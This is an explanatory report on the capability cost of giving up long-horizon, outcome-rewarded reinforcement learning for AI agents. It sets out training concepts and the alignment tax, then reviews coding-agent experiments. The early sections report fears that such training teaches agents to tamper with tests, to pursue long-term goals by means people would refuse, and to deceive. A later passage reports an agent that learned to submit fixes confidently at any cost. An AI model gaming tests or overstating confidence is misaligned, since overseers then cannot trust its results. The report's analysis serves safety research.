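# What AI Developers Would Lose by Giving Up Long-Horizon, Outcome-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning

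## What the restriction would rule out and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks and adjusting it towards the behaviour that earned more reward. Developers of the strongest language models now use RL to produce agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, with little human help. Some safety researchers would like developers to give up one form of RL, in which a model works for a long time and earns reward only for the final result. Developers who agreed could still train agents in other ways, but those agents may be weaker. Any estimate of the loss depends on exactly what the restriction forbids and which alternative training method is used for comparison.

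### How developers train a model and turn it into an agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns general patterns and knowledge from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model knows a great deal but has not been trained to do what a user asks.

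Post-training then refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers, without rewards. In RL, the model produces its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers, as in RL from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks the answer, which suits mathematics and code. Since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

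A model on its own only produces output. To make an agent, developers surround it with a scaffold, software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. Each round is one action, and the full record of actions and responses is called a trajectory.

### Episodes, horizons and rewards

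Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong day to users in some time zones, and a developer sets an agent to fix it. The agent searches the code, reproduces the error, edits a few files, runs the program, undoes one of its edits and, after 100 actions, submits its work. A set of tests then runs, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The whole attempt, from the first action to the reward, is one training episode. The reward is an outcome reward because it depends on the final result and not on how the agent reached it. The horizon is the length of the episode over which reward shapes behaviour. Here it is 100 actions, though developers also measure it in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or in hours.

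A little notation helps to show what the horizon does. Write r(t) for the reward that arrives at action t, and h for the horizon. Training strengthens or weakens action t according to the credit

G(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+h−1),

where the sum stops at the end of the episode. In the calendar example r(t) is zero for the first 99 actions and 0 or 1 for the last, and h is 100. Action 3, perhaps the opening of a particular file, therefore gets the same credit as action 100. A single episode is weak evidence about any one action, but over many thousands of episodes the habits that tend to precede passing tests become more common. Nobody has to know which of the 100 actions mattered, or how a good engineer would have gone about the job. Much of the method's appeal lies there.

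With a process reward, a judge (a person or another model) scores individual steps, giving, for example, 0.8 for writing a test that reproduces the error and 0.1 for editing an unrelated file. Scoring steps does not by itself shorten the horizon. If the horizon h stays at 100, action 3 still gets credit for the score at action 60, so the agent can learn early moves that help only by winning over the judge later. If h is 1, each action gets credit only for its own score. Horizon and type of reward are therefore separate settings, and the restriction applies to the combination of a long horizon and an outcome reward.

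Researchers who want to avoid long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL fear that it may strengthen a habit of gaming the measure, since an agent earns the same reward for passing tests whether it fixed the bug or tampered with the tests. They also fear that crediting earlier actions for the outcome of a long episode may strengthen a general tendency to pursue long-term goals, by means that people would have refused had they seen where they led. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions, and that the company had paused internal access to one such model after failures its existing tests had missed. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind is less worried about the longest-range goals. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah agreed that developers could easily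 train a model to be deceptive by accident, but expected RL over "a week or a month at most", not over a year.

There is no agreed line between long and short horizons, and proposals differ in how much they would forbid. The post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, for example, favours keeping to language modelling and using RL only where it does not greatly raise capability, which is much stricter than a limit on episode length. A restriction only on long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL would leave pretraining, SFT and RLHF on single replies untouched, but would affect the training of agents.

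### What a developer could still do

Short episodes with outcome rewards are the smallest departure from current practice. The developer splits the calendar task into pieces of perhaps ten actions, each with a result that a program can check, such as a new test that fails in the way the user described. The developer rewards the agent at the end of each piece, and only for actions within that piece. Some work is hard to split this way because it has no checkable result until late, and an agent trained on the pieces gets no credit for an early choice that makes later pieces easier.

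A developer can also keep the whole 100-action task and reward each step, with a horizon of one step or a few. The best-known version is MONA, which pairs this short horizon with an overseer's judgement of where each step will lead. The quality of the agent then depends on how good that judgement is. If the overseer does not see that the repair depends on an odd-looking edit at action 40, training will discourage that edit, whereas an outcome reward would have reinforced it.

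Imitating recorded runs requires no reward. The developer collects trajectories of people or other agents fixing bugs and uses SFT to train the model to reproduce them. When the runs come from a stronger model, this is distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as cheap and efficient but unable to advance the state of the art directly, because it needs a stronger model to exist already. If that model learned its skill through long-horizon RL, it is also unclear whether distillation complies with the restriction, since the developer would be benefiting from the forbidden method. A developer who keeps only the recorded runs that passed the tests also lets the final result influence training, though less strongly than a reward would.

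### The alignment tax

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by using a safer method. In a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. He said the tax, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, "is intended to capture that gap". *Alignment Tax*, the Alignment Forum's reference entry by markovial, counts developer time and extra computing power as well as lost performance. Its scale runs from "No Tax", where the aligned system performs as well as any other, to "Max Tax", where alignment destroys all performance.

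Published definitions disagree on whether the tax can be zero or negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence mixes several trade-offs and does not justify assuming a loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's test score after safety training from its score before, so the tax is negative if the score improves. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only drops, so a model that improves has a tax of zero.

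Some measurements show that RLHF improved models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that RLHF lowered the capability of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, made a similar point about usefulness in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people on average preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the base model GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

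*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) builds a research strategy on such findings. It argues that some safety techniques inherently make models more capable, so developers will adopt them for commercial reasons whatever they think about safety. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading developer adopted. It also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both ability and safety. This evidence would be important here because step rewards are among the permitted substitutes, but OpenAI had not published enough about o1's training to show that it used them.

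Readers of the post objected to its baseline. One argued that RLHF appears to carry no tax only when compared with the raw base model. Raters told to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness would probably produce a model at least as capable, and the tax, on this view, is the difference between that model and the actual one. Another pointed out that money spent on a safety technique carries a tax whenever it would have bought more capability elsewhere, even if the technique does some good. The post's defenders replied that a safety technique may sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a capability. That is possible, but the tax would still not be negative, because a developer with no interest in safety would adopt the technique too, making it part of the baseline.

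### The cost formula

For a restriction on a training method, the objectors' baseline is the right one. The developer who accepts the restriction competes with developers who may use every method, including all the permitted ones. Hence the cost is

cost = capability of the best unrestricted recipe − capability of the best permitted recipe, at equal compute.

A recipe means the full sequence of training stages and their data. Capability means a score on a stated measure, with the same scaffold and the same computation at the time of use. A developer free of the restriction can still choose a permitted recipe, so the best unrestricted recipe is at least as good as the best permitted one, and the true cost is zero or more. It is zero if the substitutes can supply everything that long-horizon outcome reward adds. An experiment may still produce a negative estimate, but this would mean that the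 experimenters had not found the best unrestricted recipe.

The word "best" also helps avoid overstating the cost. Suppose a model trained with long-horizon RL fixes 60% of the bugs in a test set, and the same model without that stage fixes 40%. An ablation, which simply removes the stage, shows a gap of 20 points. But the restricted developer would use the freed computing power for other training. If training on more recorded runs and short episodes brings the model to 52%, the cost is 8 points. An ablation without such a replacement therefore gives something closer to an upper bound on the cost.

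Even the 8 points reflect only the best permitted recipe found so far. Developers have put far more effort into outcome rewards than into the substitutes, and a binding restriction would presumably redirect some of that effort. Christiano allowed for this by distinguishing willingness to pay the tax from work to reduce it. The formula also does not measure safety. Canale defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target, whereas the cost here comes from giving up a method, regardless of how much safety that adds.

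### Points, months and money

Benchmark points are the easiest unit to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because the same drop matters more at some scores than at others. A drop from 60% to 52% means 20% more failures, while a drop from 98% to 90% means five times as many.

Leike proposed a measure closer to money, the extra computation the weaker model needs at the time of use to match the stronger one's score. If the weaker model must always make two attempts and keep the better, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of all tasks and one on the rest, Leike put the tax at 40%, but a commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, corrected this to 30%. Total computation is 4 × 10% for the hard tasks plus 1 × 90% for the rest, or 130% of the original. For an agent fixing bugs, the measure works only if there is a way to tell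 good attempts from bad ones, and it cannot be applied to tasks where the weaker model fails however often it tries.

To turn the gap into delay, one asks how long the permitted recipe would take to reach the score that the unrestricted recipe reaches today. If permitted scores rise by two points a month, 8 points are four months. Task length gives another route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of software tasks within agents' reach doubles about every seven months. The evaluation organisation METR expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (a different thing from the training horizon). If both kinds of developer progress at that pace,

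delay in months = 7 × log₂(unrestricted time horizon ÷ permitted time horizon).

If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, an agent limited to two-hour tasks is two doublings, or 14 months, behind a rival that manages eight-hour tasks. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the same gap would be seven months. The shorter delay would not necessarily do less harm, since each month may then matter more.

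Estimating lost revenue requires assumptions about customers, and there is no established rate for converting benchmark points into dollars. A developer whose product earns $100 million a month loses about $400 million by launching it four months late if customers wait, and more if they sign with a rival and stay there. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for models sold through a programming interface, because customers can easily switch. His evidence was weak. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, but Leike conceded that the products differed in other ways too.

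*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses a set of imagined futures to argue that which unit matters most depends on the kind of competition. If the first system past some threshold gains a decisive lead, a project that arrives 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, the same delay hardly matters, and performance and running costs determine which systems prevail.

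## Training experiments that add long-horizon reinforcement learning to coding agents

Frontier companies rarely publish scores for versions of their models trained without long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL. Research teams working on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, often score a model before and after RL. Many of these teams train coding agents, because automated tests can check whether an attempt succeeded.

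These experiments usually test agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and a copy of the project's code. Its fix counts only if the tests that exposed the problem now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are the percentage of issues fixed in a single attempt.

### One experiment step by step

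*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a complete training run at the cloud company Nebius. The team started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, which initially fixed 11.4% of the issues. Its main weakness was that it often wrote commands in a format the scaffold could not read, or issued several at once when the rules allowed one.

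The team filtered SWE-rebench, a public collection of 21,336 issues from about 3,400 Python projects, down to 7,249 training tasks. They dropped issues with unclear descriptions, known fixes that touched more than seven files, or tests that gave inconsistent results over 50 trials. Consistency matters because the tests are the only source of reward, and a test that fails at random penalizes correct fixes.

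An episode looks much like the calendar repair described earlier, and it ends when the agent submits its fix.

Before any RL, the team ran the original model ten times on each task and kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests. They then trained the model to reproduce those runs, leaving out the actions that had caused formatting errors. This form of SFT, called rejection fine-tuning, used no stronger model and raised the score to 20.5%.

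RL came next. In each round of the first stage the team sampled 300 tasks and ran the agent ten times on each. A run that took n actions earned

reward = p − (n − 10) ÷ (N − 10),

where p is 1 if the fix passes all the tests and 0 if it does not, and N is the largest number of actions allowed, 40 in this stage. The length penalty applies only from the tenth action. A fix that passes after 25 actions therefore earns 0.5, and one that passes only after all 40 earns 0, the same as a wrong fix submitted within ten. The penalty depends on the finished run as a whole, so this is still an outcome reward.

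The reward alone does not show whether a run was good for that task, since some issues are easy. The team therefore compared each run with the other attempts at the same issue:

advantage of a run = (its reward − mean reward of the ten runs) ÷ (standard deviation of the ten rewards + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three of the ten runs pass, and leave the length penalty aside. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), about 0.46. Each passing run gets (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.46, or about +1.5, and each failing run gets (0 − 0.3) ÷ 0.46, or about −0.65.

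Training then makes every token the agent wrote in a passing run more likely, and every token in a failing run less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The command that located the bug and a pointless detour get the same credit if they happened in the same run. To keep training stable, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability further within a round once it has risen by 30% or fallen by 20%.

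The formula also means that the agent learns from the pass-or-fail reward only on tasks where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If only one run in ten passes, it gets an advantage of +3 and each failure gets −0.33, so a rare success counts heavily. If all ten pass or all ten fail, the pass-or-fail reward gives every run an advantage of zero. Only the length penalty then separates the runs, and it favours shorter ones whether or not they fixed anything. A model with a 5% chance of fixing each issue on any attempt would fail all ten attempts on about 60% of issues.

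The first RL stage raised the score from 20.5% to 35.7%. For a second stage, the team doubled the action limit to 80 and the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens. The final score was 39.0%.

The second stage's 3.3-point gain is weak evidence that longer episodes help, because the team changed several other things at the same time. They removed tasks that the agent had never solved or already solved most of the time, and doubled the batch size. They also tested the earlier model with the shorter context and the final model with the longer one. On two sets of recent issues held out of training, the score went from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7% in the second stage, changes within the margin of error. The first stage had raised the scores on both sets by at least ten points.

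RL made the agent more consistent and also enabled it to fix issues it could not fix before. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues that it fixed at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0% after fine-tuning to 58.4% after RL.

In total, RL added 18.5 points to the fine-tuned model. Both methods used test results in training, but fine-tuning copied one batch of successful attempts, while RL ran for more than 100 rounds, with new attempts in each, and also learned from failures. More rounds of copying might have closed some of the gap, so 18.5 points is an upper estimate of RL's contribution.

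Golubev and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to the method. Learning is noisy because the agent gets a single reward for thousands of tokens, and they suggest also rewarding intermediate progress. The pass-or-fail reward also taught the agent to submit a fix "at any cost", and to do so confidently even when the fix was unlikely to be right. An agent that could tell its user when it was stuck would be more useful in practice, but the agent earned no reward for doing that.

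This 2025 result comes from a model that is now far behind. The model's 39.0% roughly matched the score of DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger open model of the time, in the same scaffold. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super after SFT, with no RL stage.

### Newer experiments on open models

The simplest case is the DeepSWE agent, which Luo and colleagues trained in 2025 by applying RL directly to Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, without any SFT on agent runs. (The DeepSWE benchmark, a test of long coding tasks, is unrelated.) According to Golubev and colleagues' comparison, the model's score rose from 23.0% to 42.2%.

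Other teams first train the model on runs recorded from a stronger one, which leaves RL much less to add. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) also started from Qwen3-32B. SFT on about 5,600 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4, on bugs from older collections, raised the model's score from 25.0% to 49.9%. Then 25 steps of RL on new bugs raised it to 52.4%. The team created these bugs by asking an agent to add features to existing projects and keeping the cases in which it accidentally broke a test.

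Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, took SFT further. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fixed only 6.2% of the issues. They trained it on about 60,000 runs by two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, using issues that those models solved on some attempts but not others. SFT raised the score to 57.8%, and RL with a pass-or-fail reward then added 3.6 points, for 61.4%.

Their RL stage would have collapsed without a change to the reward. Early in training, about a fifth of the runs hit a limit on time, tokens or actions before the agent submitted anything, so they earned zero reward. The team tested the unfinished work and found that about a quarter of these runs had already fixed the issue, but the agent had kept writing and rerunning tests instead of submitting. The team then changed the scaffold to submit whatever the agent had when it ran out of budget, and gave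 half the normal reward if the fix passed.

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), part of the OpenThoughts-Agent project, reports results for a small model, Qwen3-8B. On a subset of 100 SWE-bench Verified issues, the model scored 5.3% before training, 23.7% after light SFT and 35.7% after subsequent RL. With RL but no SFT, it scored 1.0%.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a larger model at Tencent, with 122 billion parameters, to carry out tasks through a command-line terminal in episodes that could run to 300 actions or more. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of 100 difficult terminal tasks, the model scored 20.0% at the start, 28.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.0% after reinforcement learning. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, its score rose from 43.8% to 49.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 64.0% after reinforcement learning.

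T1's reward gives partial credit. Each task comes with a list of checks, and the agent earns one-twentieth of a point for every check that its finished work passes. An agent that passes 10 of 20 checks on a hard task earns 0.5 without completing it, more than the 0.2 it would earn for passing all 4 checks on an easy task. The reward arrives once, at the end of the episode, and depends only on the result, so a restriction on long-horizon outcome rewards would cover it, even though the team calls it a "dense process reward".

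T1 also assigns credit differently from the Nebius run. A second model, called a critic, predicts the final reward from each point in the episode, and the credit at that point is the actual reward minus the prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.35 at the start and the episode ends with a reward of 0.50. The opening action gets credit of +0.15. If the agent then finds the cause of the fault and the prediction rises to 0.45, the next actions get only +0.05, because the critic had already predicted most of the reward. Credit can therefore vary within an episode, even though the reward comes only at the end.

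The table gives the main result from each experiment. The last column shows the net gain from RL as a share of the tasks the model failed before RL, which accounts for stronger starting models having less room to improve.

| Experiment | Model size (billion parameters) | Test | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) | Gain from RL (points) | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
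| Golubev and colleagues | 72 | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4 | 20.5 | 39.0 | 18.5 | 23% |
| DeepSWE agent | 32 | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | no SFT stage | 42.2 | 19.2 | 25% |
| Sonwane and colleagues | 32 | SWE-bench Verified | 25.0 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Song and colleagues | 32 | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 3.6 | 9% |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8 | 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified | 5.3 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 12.0 | 16% |
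| Yang and colleagues | 122 | Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 | 9.7 | 14% |

Comparisons between rows need care because scaffolds and settings differ. Without further training, Qwen3-32B scores 23.0% in the DeepSWE agent's row, 25.0% in the tests by Sonwane and colleagues, and 29.1% in those by Raoof and colleagues. That six-point spread is larger than the gain from RL in two of the rows.

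*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a flagship model with 375 billion parameters that was trained with RL before SFT. The team used RL to train five separate copies of the model on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged the copies by combining their parameters, and finished with SFT to fix the remaining weaknesses. This recipe does not fit the table because subtracting a score after SFT from a score after RL would not usefully measure the effect of RL. The flagship ranks first or second on most agent and coding tests against four open models of about the same date, although software repair is not among the five areas. RL in other areas, coding data earlier in training and the final SFT could each account for that.

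### Why the gains differ

RL adds less after a strong SFT stage. The two experiments with the best scores after SFT had the smallest gains from RL, even relative to the room left for improvement. RL cut the remaining failures by 23% in the Nebius experiment, but by only 5% and 9% in the two experiments whose agents had first been trained to imitate thousands of runs by stronger models. Much of what a weak agent learns from RL is basic practice, such as reproducing an error before editing code and submitting once the fix works, and an agent trained on good runs already does most of this.

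Singhal and colleagues also warn that very long SFT can reduce later gains from RL. They cite three earlier papers and say they have seen this in their own training at NVIDIA. Partly for this reason, their recipe places much of the learning in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and SFT that uses mostly natural software data, such as whole projects and their histories of changes. They limit agent runs to 10–15% of the midtraining data.

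Raoof and colleagues likewise conclude that "undertrained" SFT models gain more from RL. Their table compares RL on a lightly tuned model with RL on an untuned one, so it is more direct evidence that some SFT is necessary than that more SFT would be harmful.

Sonwane and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model fixed about 27% of test issues in some but not all of three attempts, both before and after SFT. This does not support one possible explanation, that imitation makes a model's attempts more alike, so that it passes or fails a task every time and there is no difference between attempts to learn from. The figures are for test issues and not training tasks, but they suggest that there are other causes too.

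Too little SFT is also a problem. The 8-billion-parameter model that went straight to RL ended at 1.0%, below its starting score. Yang and colleagues applied RL with a pass-or-fail reward to T1's base model and raised its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 43.8% to 47.2%, still short of the 49.4% that SFT had reached. Complete successes on hard tasks were too rare to provide much of a signal, so they turned to partial credit. The DeepSWE agent succeeded without SFT using a 32-billion-parameter model, but another agent, based on a 14-billion-parameter model, gained only 3.6 points from RL alone.

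Once a model has had SFT, the gain from long-horizon RL shows no clear trend with model size. Song and colleagues found a larger gain at 4 billion parameters, from 27.6% to 33.4%, than at 32 billion. Sonwane and colleagues found the reverse, with gains of 1.1 points at 14 billion and 2.5 points at 32 billion. The *K2-Horizon* team found that extensive long-horizon training made very small models prone to repetitive loops, and added a training stage to suppress the loops.

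The amount of RL matters more. Sonwane's 25 steps used about 12,800 attempts, compared with about 56,000 for T1 by its best checkpoint and more than 100,000 for the Nebius run. T1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose to 56.2% within ten steps, stayed between 55% and 57% until step 60, then reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. Stopping at step 60 would have produced about half the final gain. The 64.0% is slightly inflated because the team picked the best checkpoint using scores on this same test.

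The results also depend on the learning algorithm and the training tasks. When Yang and colleagues replaced the critic with comparisons between attempts, as in the Nebius run, the agent scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, and its reward showed no upward trend. Raoof and colleagues varied only the source of the tasks, testing eight. The agent scored 23.7% on the 100 issues before RL and 21.0% to 35.7% after it, so the least effective source slightly lowered its score.

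The best source in that comparison consisted of short programming problems, each solved by a single function of about 20 lines, with no project to explore and no work to coordinate across files. Training on these problems replaced the agent's loops of searching and thinking with a short routine of exploring, editing and submitting, which carried over to real issues. For an 8-billion-parameter model, then, some of the benefit of RL on coding does not require long tasks, and restricting only long episodes might not remove that benefit.

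RL helped most on tasks that the agent could already do some of the time, so the mix of difficulty in a test also affects the result. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, T1 scored 100% on the easy tasks before and after RL. RL raised its score on the medium tasks from 58% to 78%, but on the hard ones only from 30% to 33%. Sonwane's model also did poorly on the 95 hardest issues in SWE-bench Verified, succeeding in 1 of 285 attempts after RL, compared with 8 after further SFT on the same kind of bugs. Sonwane's team suggests that the RL algorithm gets no signal from problems that the model always fails.

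### The comparison with a restricted developer

The gains in the table probably overstate what developers would lose by giving up long-horizon RL, because nothing replaces the missing RL stage. Two of the experiments include an alternative. When Sonwane and colleagues replaced RL with SFT on 1,200 recorded runs on the new bugs, their model scored 51.9%, compared with 52.4% for RL. With all their recorded runs in one SFT stage, it scored 54.6%, higher than with RL.

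The RL run used 3,200 processor-hours (64 processors for 50 hours), 40 times the 80 used by the main SFT run (8 processors for 10 hours). The SFT figure excludes the work of producing the recorded runs with Claude Sonnet 4, but the comparison was still far from equal compute. A fair test would also have applied RL to the 54.6% model, since a developer free to use every method would start from there.

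Raoof and colleagues tested the other alternative, training the 8-billion-parameter model with SFT alone on 100,000 recorded runs. They compared it with the version that had light SFT followed by RL. The SFT-only model scored higher on the full SWE-bench Verified, at 38.9% against 31.9%, but lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 10.9% against 13.5%. Their averages across seven agent tests were almost equal, at 27.4% for the SFT-only model and 27.9% for the RL model.

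A fair comparison also requires equal computation at the time of use, but the RL agents work for longer. T1 averaged 94 turns in one evaluation, about three times as many as the same model after SFT alone. In Song and colleagues' tests, the RL agent averaged 111 turns and the SFT agent 94. Part of the gain from RL therefore comes from using more computation on each task. That can be worthwhile, but a restricted developer could use the same computation in another way.

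Song and colleagues tested one such way. They ran each agent eight times on every issue and used a separate model to choose among the eight fixes by simulating the tests. The SFT agent rose from 57.8% to 70.2% and the RL agent from 61.4% to 70.8%, which narrowed the gap from 18 of the 500 issues to 3. Leike measures the alignment tax as the extra computation a weaker model needs to catch up, so the tax would be finite here. This result depends on having a good way to choose between fixes, and software with clear tests is unusually favourable for that.

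### How far the results carry to frontier training

The experiments show that outcome-rewarded RL can improve a coding agent after SFT, on models from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, and that SFT on good recorded runs can match a modest RL stage. Whether the same holds for a company at the frontier depends largely on where it would get its recorded runs.

Song's and Sonwane's teams copied models much better than their own. The leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so its position is closer to that of the Nebius team, whose SFT used only the model's own successes and added 9 points, while RL then added 18.5. The DeepSWE agent, which learned without a teacher, gained about as much from RL. If that comparison holds, the small gains in the teacher-based experiments understate what a leading company would lose. They may be about right for a company some months behind, if the restriction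 allows it to learn from a stronger model's output. Neither teacher-free experiment tried the other substitutes a leader could use, such as recorded runs by skilled people or many rounds of copying the model's own successes.

The tasks are also shorter than those that companies now sell agents to do. Sonwane and colleagues found that the average fix in SWE-bench Verified changes 1.2 files. Episodes in these experiments lasted from a few dozen to a few hundred actions, whereas current agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day. Recorded examples of such work are more expensive to collect, which would make outcome rewards more valuable, but success is also rarer, which makes those rewards harder to learn from. The three-point gain on the hard tasks in T1's tests suggests that rare success can greatly hinder learning when the training budget is small.

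Skill gained from RL on one kind of task may not carry over to a company's other products. Raoof and colleagues tested DeepSWE, an agent trained on software repair, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It scored 4.9%, against 7.5% for the model it started from, although it beat that model on tests of tool use and general assistance. T1's gains may similarly depend on its scaffold, because Yang and colleagues trained and tested it in the same one, an advantage the commercial models in their comparison did not have. A frontier company trains on many kinds of task and in many scaffolds, so it would presumably see broader gains than either team.

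The recipes that larger developers choose are indirect evidence of how much they expect from RL. NVIDIA's researchers want to keep SFT short so that RL can add more afterwards, which makes sense only if they expect RL to add more than the shorter SFT loses. The *K2-Horizon* team spent 4.7 of the flagship's 13.3 days of post-training on RL and 8.6 on SFT. Simply removing the RL stage from a recipe tuned around it would exaggerate what developers lose by giving up RL, because a recipe designed without RL from the start would perform better.

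## Experiments that change the length of training episodes

A milder restriction would allow outcome rewards and cap only the length of each training episode. The loss to developers would then depend on how well agents trained in short episodes handle long tasks from users.

Short episodes have the clear advantage of less noisy credit. With a plain outcome reward, as in the Nebius run, every action in an episode gets the same credit. Suppose each of an episode's h actions adds a small, independent amount to the final reward, with the same variance. The credit for action 3 then includes the contributions of the other h − 1 actions, which are noise when judging action 3. The variance of this noise is proportional to h − 1, and so is the number of episodes needed to learn whether action 3 helped. Learning this from 100-action episodes therefore takes 99 ÷ 9 = 11 times as many attempts as learning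 it from 10-action episodes. Each attempt is also ten times as long, so the computation rises about 110-fold. This number is only illustrative, because real actions depend on one another and a critic like T1's removes some of the noise.

Short training episodes give some skills no chance to develop. An agent limited to ten actions will seldom write a fix, discover that it fails and work out why.

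### Repairing software in a single reply

The shortest possible episode is a single action. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model at Meta on episodes of this length. The model receives the text of an issue and the full contents of the files that need changing, along with some irrelevant files. It reasons at length and then writes the whole fix in one reply, without running any code. A badly formatted reply receives −1, and any other reply receives a score between 0 and 1 for its textual similarity to the fix that the project's developers adopted. Because this reward requires no working test environments, the team could train on the public history of millions of code changes. They acknowledge that a correct fix scores low if it is written differently from the original.

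Wei and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested how well models fixed SWE-bench Verified issues when given the right files and one attempt. The original model fixed 5.4% of the issues, a version trained with SFT fixed 29.6%, and the RL version fixed 34.8%. Their best-known result, 41.0%, comes from a fixed pipeline in which the model chooses the files, then writes 500 candidate fixes and the tests used to choose among them. With 20 candidates the score was 33.6%. They did not test the model as an agent, so SWE-RL does not show how much fine-tuning the model would need to become one. They name the lack of interaction as a limitation, since the model cannot learn from what happens when its code runs.

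Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took that further step at Moonshot AI in *Kimi-Dev*. They noted that RL on agent runs often becomes unstable beyond a few dozen actions, and proposed teaching the component skills first. They midtrained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens of software data and used SFT on examples of long reasoning. They then used single-reply RL to teach it two tasks, writing a fix and writing a test that exposes the bug, with a reward of 1 or 0 based on the result of running the code. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on 5,016 agent runs recorded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As an agent with up to 100 actions per problem, it solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt.

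No stage of this recipe used long-horizon RL. The Nebius agent, from the same Qwen2.5-72B family, reached 39.0% with long-horizon RL. The comparison is loose, because Nebius used neither a stronger model's runs nor a large midtraining stage, but it shows that a developer with both can train an agent that is competent for that period under a strict cap.

The team also measured how much agent data the earlier training saved. The original base model reached its best single-attempt score after fine-tuning on all 5,016 runs, about 400 million tokens. Kimi-Dev matched that score after 100 runs, about 8 million tokens. Single-reply RL accounts for only part of the saving, since the version that had only been through midtraining reached the same score after 200 runs. Before any fine-tuning on agent runs, Kimi-Dev did worse as an agent than the version without RL. The team suspects that RL had fitted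 the model too closely to the format of its single-reply tasks.

The gap between single-reply skill and agent skill was much wider in a larger experiment. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 230-billion-parameter ByteDance model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The original model wrote correct kernels that ran faster than the code from PyTorch's automatic compiler on 27.2% of 250 tasks. After single-reply RL, it did so on only 14.1%, even though the test let it work as an agent. After the full recipe, which included RL episodes of up to 150 actions, it did so on 96.8%.

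Episode length does not explain all of this 83-point difference, because the full recipe also included fine-tuning on the model's own successful agent runs, advance training for the critic and 150 further steps of RL. A restricted developer would keep the fine-tuning, but the ablation has no score for a model that stopped after that step. Still, the task suits long episodes unusually well. Speed depends on hardware details that are hard to predict from reading code, so a good kernel writer measures, changes something and measures again, which a model cannot practise if it stops after one reply.

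### Recovering from a failed fix

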